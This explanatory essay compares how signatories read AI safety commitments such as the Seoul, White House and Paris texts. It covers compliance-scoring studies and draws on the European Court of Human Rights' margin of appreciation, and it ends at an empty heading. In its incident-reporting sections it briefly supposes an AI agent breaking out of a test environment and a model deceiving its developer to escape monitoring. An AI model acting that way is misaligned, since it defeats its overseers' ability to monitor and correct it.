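# Managing divergent interpretations of shared AI safety principles and commitments

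## What has been signed, and how readings of it part

Since 2019, governments and AI companies have endorsed a series of shared texts on AI safety. The texts cover topics such as testing models before release, reporting serious incidents and keeping humans in control. Few are legally binding, and their wording leaves much open to interpretation. For example, a company must do what is "appropriate", or share information that is "timely". Each signatory (a government or company that has endorsed a text, whether or not it is legally binding) therefore has to work out for itself what it has promised. A signatory's reading of a commitment is what it thinks the commitment requires it to do.

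Two signatories can endorse the same sentence in good faith and interpret it differently for years. The difference tends to emerge late, when one is about to release a model that the other thinks the text prohibits. Managing divergent interpretations means finding such differences earlier, deciding which ones matter, and narrowing those. Treaty lawyers and human rights judges have long done this, and some of their methods apply to AI.

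### The texts and their legal force

A treaty creates legal duties for its parties, the states it binds. Most texts on AI are weaker. A non-binding agreement is a written agreement between states or international organisations that creates no rights or obligations under international law. A company pledge is a public commitment that no law required the company to make. The main texts are as follows.

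| Date | Text | Who endorsed it | Legal force | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019, revised May 2024 | OECD AI Principles | OECD members, some other governments and the EU | Non-binding | An OECD committee reports on progress |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven AI companies, more later | Company pledge | No monitoring body |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 governments, for developers to follow | Non-binding | Developers may file reports through the OECD |
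| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Non-binding | Further summits |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | Company pledge | Companies publish their own frameworks |
| September 2024 (opened for signature) | Council of Europe convention on AI | States and the EU | Binds those that ratify, once in force | A conference of the parties |
| September 2026 | White House Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Six companies | Company pledge, "morally binding" | A White House task force sets deadlines |
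| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Governments and companies together | Non-binding | No monitoring body |

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, produced the oldest and most general of these. Its definition of an "AI system" has arguably had more practical effect than the principles that accompany it, because lawmakers, including the European Union's, based their own definitions on it.

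Three texts followed in the second half of 2023. At the White House, companies promised, among other things, to test new models for security risks before release. The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers, named after the Hiroshima summit where the work began. At Bletchley Park in England, the United States and China both signed a declaration that recorded a shared worry about "serious, even catastrophic" harm and a plan to keep talking. The declaration contains almost no duties specific enough to violate. The Hiroshima code has since acquired a reporting framework. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, note that officials updated this framework in May 2026, but that the G7 leaders' texts of the following month did not mention the Hiroshima process.

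The Seoul commitments went further. Sixteen companies, among them Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in France. Such a framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It centers on thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the company must add safeguards or stop. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the copy held by the policy archive AGORA, commits a company "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds. Some companies met the publication deadline and others missed it.

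The only treaty in the table comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. A state that signs the treaty becomes a party only once it has ratified it and the treaty is in force.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which has the same date and six signers, so it is very likely the same document. "Morally binding" is not a legal category, and the phrase doesn't specify what happens to a company that falls short. In December the White House task force set dates for four of the promises, but LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety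 pledges from major frontier model developers* that the consequences of missing those dates were still unknown.

Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down. All signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to early warning systems for serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that did not sign. It also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the text lacks teeth.

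Even the list of signatories differs between the Canadian and Dutch copies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, with a note that the statement remains open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments. It lists nine companies, omitting Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list.

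The wording also differs. The Dutch copy and the host's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the matters on which the signatories want urgent results. The Canadian copy does not include the word, most likely because of late editing. A future dispute could still depend on that word, and it would help to establish first which copy each side endorsed.

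The Dumfries House Principles are the most recent text and the most general. Ditchley, a British foundation that convenes leaders from politics and business, published the ten principles on 4 December 2026 (Ditchley, 2026). They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI companies. The foundation said the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026).

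### Five ways readings part

Neither the Seoul commitments nor the Paris Call names a body that could rule on what its words mean, so a signatory's reading stands until someone persuades the signatory to change it. That requires knowing which of five kinds of difference is involved, because evidence that settles one kind often doesn't help with another.

Signatories may differ over what a term means. For example, the Paris Call refers to "qualified independent evaluators". A developer might consider a firm independent even if the developer pays it and can edit its report, while a government might accept only an evaluator that is free to publish its findings.

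Readings may differ over which models or actors a commitment covers. Where the 2023 White House commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which they illustrated with GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every large model of today. If the frontier moves with the industry, a developer can exclude its newest model when a competitor's is more powerful. The Seoul definition, which covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, is ambiguous in the same way.

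Companies may set different thresholds for when a model is too dangerous. One may treat a model as too dangerous once it gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and another only once it could replace an expert. Both can comply with the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets its own thresholds.

Companies also disagree about timing. The Paris Call favours sharing "timely information" about serious incidents. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, one company may take "timely" to mean within three days and another to mean after its own inquiry has finished.

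The last difference is over what counts as proof. A company may regard a model card, a published document that reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, as enough to show that it did the testing. A government may want the raw results, or an outsider to repeat the tests. The Seoul text is closer to the companies' view. Companies demonstrate compliance by publishing a framework, which is mostly a statement of what they intend to do, and they assess for themselves whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

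Real disputes mix these, which can mislead. Suppose a developer discloses nothing about a powerful model that it uses only in-house. Under the Paris Call, the first question is whether the disclosure clause covers such a model, but critics will call the silence secrecy, as though the dispute were about how much to disclose. The clause on shutdown mechanisms expressly includes training and internal use, while the disclosure clause doesn't mention them. More detail about the model would not settle whether it is covered. The developer can argue that the omission exempts internal models, and a critic can answer that a duty to disclose "known risks" applies wherever the model runs, without having to say so.

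### Breach, change of policy and refusal

A different reading of a commitment is easy to confuse with a breach, a change of policy or a refusal. Among the White House deadlines that LaCasse lists, the task force expects the six companies to launch internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Suppose one of them launches nothing. If the company accepts that the commitment called for a new team, it has breached the commitment. If it argues that a team it set up in 2024 is enough, it has a different reading, which may be good or poor. If it announces that it no longer intends to have such a team, it has changed its policy, though its reading may not have changed. A developer that never signed has refused the commitment and cannot breach it.

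Cases are awkward when a company offers its reading of a commitment only after falling short of it. A company that says in January that it always took "launch" to mean "maintain" may be sincere, but what it wrote in September, before it had anything to defend, is better evidence of what it thought it was signing.

The Seoul commitments blur the line further by expressly allowing companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as the companies explain the changes publicly. On one reading, a company that loosens its framework and explains why is keeping its promise. It is debatable whether a company may also abandon a threshold altogether.

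A government can refuse to sign a declaration without disagreeing with its substance. In February 2025, at an earlier Paris summit, 58 countries signed a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United Kingdom and the United States did not. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain objected because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and left out national security. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that a British government spokesperson also said the country agreed with much of it. The United States gave no formal reason at the time, but Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against over-regulation. A count of signatures therefore misses the difference between the two refusals, since Britain apparently found the declaration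 too vague and the United States apparently disliked its direction.

Lawyers have names for several ways that parties to a treaty disclose or settle their readings of it. An interpretive declaration is a signatory's statement, usually made at signature, of how it understands a provision. A subsequent agreement is a later agreement among the parties on what the treaty means or how it applies. Subsequent practice is what the parties do in applying the treaty, and it serves as evidence of the treaty's meaning. The European Court of Human Rights also allows some differences between states through the margin of appreciation, which is room to decide how to meet a shared obligation, subject to the Court's review. These devices were not designed for company pledges and apply to them loosely.

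### Why signatories accept loose wording

Experienced negotiators keep choosing vague words despite the difficulty they cause. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave one explanation in a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One person wants to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and another because some obscure plant may yield a medicine, and all of them can support the same law. Sunstein called such agreements incompletely theorised because nobody has had to settle the deeper question. He also described the reverse, common in constitutions, where people accept a general principle but disagree about the cases that fall under it.

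AI texts contain agreements on both particulars and principles. The Seoul promise to publish a framework by a certain date is agreement on an act. Companies can make it whether they fear human extinction or regulators, and anyone can check whether the document appeared. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports the Dumfries principle that humans must always be in control. Agreement on that principle leaves every hard case open, such as whether a person who approves a thousand of an agent's decisions an hour is in control of it. Sunstein mainly praised agreement on particulars, so that praise applies less to a text that contains only principles.

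Ambiguity can also be deliberate. Negotiators who know that they disagree may choose wording that each side can defend to its own supporters. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland, committed its participants to use their influence to bring about the disarmament of paramilitary groups within two years. It did not make clear whether the IRA had to disarm before Sinn Féin, its political ally, could sit in government. Clearer wording would probably have prevented a deal. But the question remained unresolved, and in February 2000 the British government suspended the new Northern Irish executive over it. The IRA finished disarming only in 2005.

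Some of the vagueness also comes from ignorance. Nobody in 2024 could specify the right tests for models that did not yet exist, and the Seoul text allows approaches to change because of the "evolving state of the science". This vagueness should shrink as knowledge improves, but deliberate ambiguity can remain however much research is done.

Outsiders cannot always tell which of these produced a given phrase, but the wording sometimes offers a clue. In the Paris Call, developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Scientific uncertainty might explain the first hedge, but it hardly explains the second, which would let a developer argue that its existing practices are enough. The second hedge looks like a compromise between people who wanted outside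 testing and people who wanted no new duties.

Loose wording does attract more signatories, including important ones such as China at Bletchley and Zhipu.ai, which signed alongside its American competitors at Seoul. Stricter texts might well have lost them. Precise wording also dates quickly in this field. The models named in the 2023 White House text were a sensible marker of the frontier when the companies signed, but newer models had overtaken them within a year.

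The case against loose wording is that it hides disagreement from the public, and sometimes from the signatories. They announce a consensus and carry on as before. When the disagreement does surface, nobody can point to clear wording that shows anyone else is wrong. Britain made roughly this objection in 2025. Yet the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Call includes Britain, even though the Call is hedged, so the British government evidently does not consider loose wording enough reason to refuse to sign.

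Much seems to depend on what happens after signing. Northern Ireland's agreement survived its ambiguity partly because an independent commission kept working on disarmament, which the agreement had left unresolved, while two governments pressed for an answer. The White House commitment of September 2026 had dates attached within little more than two months. On incident reporting, the Paris signatories have so far only recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

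## Finding where the readings differ

Few signatories publish their reading of a commitment, so researchers who compare readings have had to infer them from how governments define a shared term, which rules they write under it, and what companies did after signing. Definitions are the easiest to collect. Conduct is probably the best guide to what a signatory thinks it committed to, but outsiders can see only part of that conduct.

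### Comparing definitions

The simplest method is to compare the definitions side by side. Probasco and Curlee (2023), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), did this for the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*. All five governments adhere to the OECD principles, and their national guidance uses the same six terms: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The researchers chose high-level documents for each country, labelled the passages that explained each term, and grouped the labels over several rounds of reading.

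| Country | Accountability | Who gets an explanation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Human oversight; people affected can challenge a decision and may get compensation | Users, creators, legal representatives, the public | The outcome |
| Canada | Humans can intervene in higher-impact systems; a named official answers for each government system | Affected users | That AI is in use, how it works, its training data, the outcome |
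| Japan | Responsibility goes to whoever can reduce the harm; people affected take part | Decided case by case | The outcome |
| United Kingdom | People affected can challenge a decision; records meet an "auditable standard" | Affected users, staff who rely on the system, auditors | That AI is in use, how it works, the outcome |
| United States | Humans answer for harm, with none of the details above | Affected users and "others, as appropriate" | How it works, the outcome |

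Probasco and Curlee did not consider these differences serious disagreements, but they worried about what would happen once governments built detailed rules on them. For example, a company could find that one country expects an explanation to include data that another wants kept private.

The gaps in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The Canadian directive covers only the government's own systems, while the British material is detailed guidance on a data protection law, and the researchers concede that it goes much further than most of the other documents. If the British guidance covers something that the Japanese principles don't, that may be because the British document is longer. The comparison also describes the documents as they stood in 2023, and three of them changed substantially or gained new guidance while the research was under way.

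Faveri and Bhasin found the same mix of shared vocabulary and different content in a larger comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), which coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 national strategies. Ethical use of AI appeared in 68 of them, but the strategies diverged on human rights goals, public participation and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Governments that all endorse "ethical AI" may therefore mean different things by it, although a strategy that omits human rights may only reflect other priorities.

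Comparing documents also misses readings that nobody has written down. *Lost in Translation* (2026) drew on participants' own accounts of familiar AI ethics principles. The participants understood fairness as equity in who gets included, with allowance for structural inequality, rather than as equal outcomes. Someone who compared only official texts would have missed this difference and recorded agreement on the word. The paper calls the distance between a principle's intended meaning and its local one a "translation gap".

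Applying a definition to cases helps show where people read it differently. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California and New York now agree on paper, because New York has adopted California's definition, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes. An earlier New York version had tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

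*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested the Californian and EU definitions against possible incidents. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the developer knows of no injury, neither definition is likely to require a report yet, because both mostly apply only after harm has occurred. If a model in ordinary use deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, California requires a report before anyone is hurt, but the EU definition generally does not. This difference can be found in the wording alone, but the cases make it easier to see.

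### Coding the rules

Vague definitions can accompany quite specific rules, so a second approach is to compare the rules. The Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation, did this for 11 AI rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) describes how the team went through the texts paragraph by paragraph, tagged every provision with a type of requirement, and matched each type to one of the five OECD principles. A duty to label AI-generated images, for instance, gets the same tag in every country, whatever the local law calls it.

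Fritz and Giardini (2024) report in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* that the seven jurisdictions applied 74 types of requirement a total of 744 times. Only three types appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in only one or two.

Governments differed in how much attention they gave a principle, the kinds of rule they used for it, and the details of those rules. Fritz and Giardini show this by comparing how China and the EU treated fairness. China devoted over 30% of its requirements to fairness and the EU about 15%. Both used data protection and non-discrimination rules, but China added content moderation and the EU added human oversight. Their non-discrimination rules also differed in detail. China required providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically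 discriminatory content, and providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent price discrimination. The EU banned some practices, such as social scoring, and required developers of "high-risk" systems to guard against biased training data.

Rulebooks that all include a requirement can still differ in its scope and detail. All 11 rulebooks included some form of technical disclosure, but Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024), in *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, found that Brazil's bill covered every AI system in limited detail, while the EU covered only high-risk systems and general-purpose models and specified what their developers must disclose. A developer of a low-risk chatbot would have to make technical disclosures under the Brazilian bill but perhaps not under the EU Act.

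The percentages can be misleading. Seven jurisdictions with 74 possible requirements each could produce at most 518 combinations, so the total of 744 must count some requirements more than once in the same jurisdiction. A government that repeats a duty in several places may therefore appear to care more about it. The count also gives a ban and a notice requirement equal weight.

The texts also differed in legal status. In 2024 the Argentine, Brazilian, Canadian and South Korean ones were only bills, and the American ones did not directly bind companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act has since taken effect, in January 2026, according to the OECD (2026). The researchers, not the governments, sorted the rules under the OECD principles, and China has not adhered to those principles, though it has endorsed a G20 version. The coding is good evidence that rules differ but weaker evidence that governments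 read a shared promise differently, because a government may have older laws that already cover part of what was promised.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) improves the method by recording absences. Of its 105 records on serious-incident reporting, 27 describe a provision that imposes or recommends some form of reporting. The other 78 are confirmed absences, which are more informative than empty cells because the researchers looked for a provision and found none. The study also found a binding law that leaves timing open. The EU's AI Act sets graduated deadlines for some incident reports, but developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" need only report "without undue delay", with no set number of days. The Paris Call's term "timely" also sets no specific deadline.

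### Scoring what companies did

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared what companies promised with what they did. Sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators based on the commitments' wording, and wrote criteria for what would count as a yes on each. With 16 companies, this gave 480 pairs of company and indicator.

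The four researchers accepted only evidence published by the companies themselves by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. An AI search tool helped them find documents their manual search had missed. Because the White House had changed the scope of the text between signings, they scored each company on its flagship model. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores.

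| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find dangers) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

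The companies' mean score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% (25 of the 30 indicators). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. The first companies to sign also scored higher than later signatories, but this is nearly the same finding, because the Forum's six members were among the seven original signatories. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' businesses already fitted the commitments better. If so, it is hard to tell from the scores whether signing changed any company's behaviour.

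The paper gives the average score for the security of model weights as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The appendix supports 22.9%, since its matrix awards 11 of 48 possible points. The researchers gave three of those points to Palantir, a data analytics company, by default because they did not consider it a frontier model developer. With Palantir at zero, the total would be 8 of 48, or 17%, so the abstract probably reflects an earlier round of scoring. That would also explain why the text counts eleven companies at zero when the matrix has ten. To judge the companies' conduct, it would be better to leave Palantir out, which gives 8 of 45, or about 18%.

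### How often the scorers agreed

Before discussion, the two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. The raw figure overstates how consistently the scorers judged, because two people who answer yes or no will often agree by chance.

Cohen's kappa is a standard correction. It takes the agreement that chance alone would leave to achieve, and measures how much of it the scorers achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The calculation needs the share of points that each scorer awarded at first. Suppose, as an illustration, that both awarded about 53%, the same as the final average. They would then both say yes by chance 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53) and both say no 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47), so chance agreement is about 50%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there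 could have been:

(0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The result isn't very sensitive to that assumption. If both scorers had awarded 60% of the points, kappa would be about 0.49. On a widely used scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and "substantial" starts at 0.61.

A kappa near 0.5 suggests that the commitments' wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. The scorers belonged to one team, worked with the same rubric and had no stake in the answer, yet they disagreed on 117 pairs, almost one in four. A company's lawyer and a government official would presumably disagree more often.

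Wang and colleagues attribute the splits to the uneven detail in the companies' documents as well as to wording, and kappa cannot separate the two causes. They were also still refining their criteria as disagreements came up, so some of the splits may reflect an unfinished rubric. A count of the 117 splits by indicator would be more useful than the total, because it would show which phrases caused disagreement.

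### How far to trust the scores

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough published proof. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security for its model weights has good reasons not to describe it, and would score zero if it didn't. A company could also raise its score just by publishing more about what it already does.

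Some companies received points for promises that did not apply to them. Eight of the 16 had no models that produced audio or images, yet each received all four points for watermarking. Those 32 points and Palantir's three make 35 points awarded for no conduct. Excluding those cases, the companies earned 221 of 445 points, and the mean falls from 53.3% to just under 50%.

The hardest problem is that the rubric is itself an interpretation of the text, and sometimes a demanding one. The commitment on reporting flaws asked companies to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The rubric scored these alternatives as two separate indicators, so five companies that had done one of the two scored 50%, although on a natural reading they had kept the promise. If either alternative is enough, half of the companies met this commitment,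 but the average score under the rubric was only 34%.

The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments. The rubric required a sustained channel for nonpublic information, and only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified. A company still negotiating such a channel could fairly say it was working toward one.

In other places the rubric was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for helpful steps without deducting for harmful ones. Another team could defend deducting for them, and Meta would then lose the point without having changed its conduct.

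These choices don't make it a poor study. The researchers published a justification for every score, so outsiders can find the choices and disagree with them. The researchers also recommend clearer commitments that the public can verify. But a score of 53% measures a company's documented conduct against one team's reading of the commitments, and a company that disputes its score may be disputing that reading.

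Later scoring projects have measured other things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) graded companies on how much they disclosed, and the average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, compared with 53.3% on the White House commitments. The two results are compatible, since a company can be very open about its models without having done everything it promised the White House. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated companies' written policies.

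### Building a table of readings

Someone preparing for a negotiation or a review can combine these methods in a table with one row for each signatory's reading of each duty. A workable procedure is:

1. Choose one official copy of the text and record which it is. Split it into separate duties, and keep every "or" and "work toward", because small words can decide whether a company has complied.
2. Copy out each signatory's own explanation of the duty, with its date. Give statements from before any dispute the most weight. If there are none, write "silent" and do not guess. Record legal force in a separate column, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) did for 49 policy documents, so that strict but voluntary guidance does not pass for law.
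3. Write short cases close to the likely boundary and work out what each reading requires in them. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) applied the generative AI policies of 20 Australian universities to 15 set cases, and coders could answer "Indeterminate". A forced yes or no would have hidden the vagueness.
4. Try the method on a small batch first. The raters in *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) began with 30 items, and the team revised its instructions wherever agreement was low. Save the answers from before the revision. Most researchers treat early disagreement as noise, but here it shows which phrases people understand differently.
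5. Have a second person code a sample without seeing the first person's answers. In the university study the second coder took 75 of the 300 rows and covered every university and every case. Report agreement with a correction for chance. Kappa works for two coders. For larger groups there is Krippendorff's alpha, which *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used for its human coders.
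6. Label each difference as one of meaning, coverage, threshold, timing or proof.
7. Send the signatories their rows before publishing. The transparency index gave companies their provisional scores in August and September 2025, and most of the changes at that stage came from their replies. If a signatory's answer differs from what it wrote earlier, keep both with their dates.

Language models can do much of the first pass, and *Between Niti and Nyaya* used them for its coding. But agreement among several models is poor evidence that a reading is right. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), which used three models to annotate privacy policies, warns that their agreement reflects a clear prompt and a tractable task, and cannot replace agreement among human experts. A second coder should therefore be a person, preferably one who did not write the prompt.

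Wang and colleagues disagreed with some companies' accounts of how they had kept their promises. Such a table would show two of those disputes like this.

| Duty | Company's reading | Competing reading | Case that separates them | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work toward sharing information on risks | Meta: publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits is enough | Only sharing beyond public disclosure counts | A company publishes a model card and tells other developers nothing more | Meaning |
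| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Salesforce: its existing bug bounty counts | The bounty must expressly cover AI systems | An outsider finds a flaw in a model that the bounty's terms don't mention | Coverage |

Salesforce could probably settle the disagreement in the second row by stating whether its programme covers its models. More facts about Meta would not settle the disagreement in the first row, because the two sides agree on what Meta published but disagree about whether publishing counts as sharing.

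## Deciding how much difference to allow

A table of readings usually shows more differences than signatories have time to negotiate, and many are harmless. If one company gives outside testers three weeks with a model and another gives them four, both may well be keeping the same promise. The European Court of Human Rights has the longest record of deciding which differences to tolerate. It hears complaints that a member state of the Council of Europe has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that sets out rights in short, general terms for what are now 46 quite different countries.

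The European Court of Human Rights uses the margin of appreciation, a literal translation of a French term for administrative discretion. The European Commission of Human Rights, which used to screen cases for the Court, introduced the idea in the 1950s, when Greece complained about British emergency measures in Cyprus. A government in an emergency could plausibly claim to know things that judges in Strasbourg did not. The Court later extended the reasoning to ordinary restrictions on rights, where that claim is weaker but still has some merit.

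### How the Court reviews a national decision

The leading case is *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside, a publisher, had bought the British rights to *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book for schoolchildren with a 26-page section on sex. In 1971 the police seized more than a thousand copies, and a London court fined him £50 for possessing obscene books for gain. The same book was on sale in Denmark, France, West Germany and several other European countries. Handyside complained that Britain had violated his freedom of expression.

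The Convention allows states to restrict expression on certain conditions. The Court first asked whether the restriction had a basis in law, which nobody disputed, since Britain had obscenity statutes. It then asked whether the restriction served one of the aims listed in the Convention, and accepted the protection of morals. Finally, it asked whether the restriction was "necessary in a democratic society", the condition that decides most such cases. The judges read "necessary" as weaker than "indispensable" but stronger than words such as "useful" or "desirable". A restriction has to meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim, and the national authorities have to give relevant and sufficient reasons for it.

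The Court still had to decide how closely to review the English judges' decision. Most members of the Commission thought it should check only that the judges had acted reasonably, in good faith and within their margin. A minority wanted the Court to read the book and decide for itself. The Court took a position between the two. National authorities would make the first assessment, because Europe had no uniform idea of morals and they knew their own societies better than an international judge could. The Court would then review that assessment, including the reasons behind it. It noted that the book was aimed at readers aged 12 to 18 and found that the English judges were entitled to think it would harm many of them. Handyside lost by 13 votes to one. Denmark and Britain had treated the same book in opposite ways under the same article without either breaching it.

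Britain lost *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979). The newspaper had planned an article on whether the company that sold thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, had tested the drug properly. English courts banned the article because families were still suing the company. The ban had a legal basis and the legitimate aim of maintaining the authority of the judiciary, but the Court found by 11 votes to nine that it was unnecessary. The majority allowed Britain less room because it considered the authority of the judiciary a far more objective notion than morals, and one on which European laws had much in common.

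The nine dissenters answered that judicial institutions and procedures also vary from country to country. They had a point, because much depends on whether judges label an aim "objective", and that label is open to argument. AI commitments have the same problem. A promise to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is closer to *Sunday Times*, and a promise that a model will treat people fairly is closer to *Handyside*, but even the pathogen test requires judging how much help is too much.

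### What widens the margin and what narrows it

The Court leaves states the least room where a right is central to a person's life or identity. The Convention's ban on torture and inhuman treatment is absolute, so states cannot weigh it against other interests. They have much more latitude in areas such as taxation and housing policy.

Agreement among European states, which lawyers call European consensus, also matters. The Court surveys the law of the member states, and where most have settled on an answer, a state that differs needs stronger reasons. The effect is clearest in a series of British cases about whether the state had to legally recognise a transgender person's new gender. The Court found no violation of the right to private life in 1986 (by 12 votes to three), 1990 (10 to eight) and 1998 (11 to nine), but unanimously found one in *Christine Goodwin v United Kingdom* (2002).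 British law had hardly changed in the meantime. European states still disagreed about the practical details, but the judges gave more weight to a continuing international trend towards recognition.

No fixed number of states makes a consensus, and sometimes even a large majority isn't enough. In *A, B and C v Ireland* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that most member states allowed abortion on broader grounds than Ireland did, but it still left Ireland a broad margin, partly because states did not agree on when life begins.

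That case also shows how moral uncertainty widens the margin, and scientific uncertainty has a similar effect. *Evans v United Kingdom* (2007) concerned a woman who wanted to use frozen embryos after her former partner had withdrawn his consent. The Court accepted the British rule that both had to consent, citing sensitive ethical questions, fast-moving science and the lack of common ground among states. In *S.H. and Others v Austria* (2011), it accepted Austrian limits on the use of donated eggs and sperm, but added that states had to keep such a fast-developing field under review. A company can fairly say today that nobody knows the right test for a new capability, but that answer will be less acceptable in two years if the company hasn't reviewed the question.

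The Court also considers how carefully the state made its decision. When it ruled against Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners in *Hirst v United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), it noted that Parliament had apparently never weighed whether a blanket ban was proportionate. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld a ban on political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, giving considerable weight to the detailed scrutiny of the ban by Parliament and the British courts. This approach, known as process-based review, suits reviewers who know less about the subject than those they review, as reviewers of AI developers usually do. But it also favors well-documented decisions, and a company can decide first and then commission documents that make the decision look carefully considered.

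In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the Court held that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. If the absence of common practice widens the margin, the first state to use a new technology would otherwise seem to get the most freedom. The police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of an 11-year-old boy whom a court had acquitted, and of a man whose case prosecutors had dropped. England, Wales and Northern Ireland were the only places in the Council of Europe that allowed the police to keep such material indefinitely from anyone suspected of a recordable offence, whatever their age. The Court unanimously found a violation.

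This principle is attractive for frontier AI, where a leading developer will often be able to say truthfully that no established practice exists for what it is doing. But the judges in that case could see what a reasonable alternative looked like, because most other European states already limited how long the police could keep such material, and Scotland, inside the same country, had a narrower scheme that worked. Someone who applies the principle to a model with no close equivalent may have nothing to compare it with.

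### Aims and means

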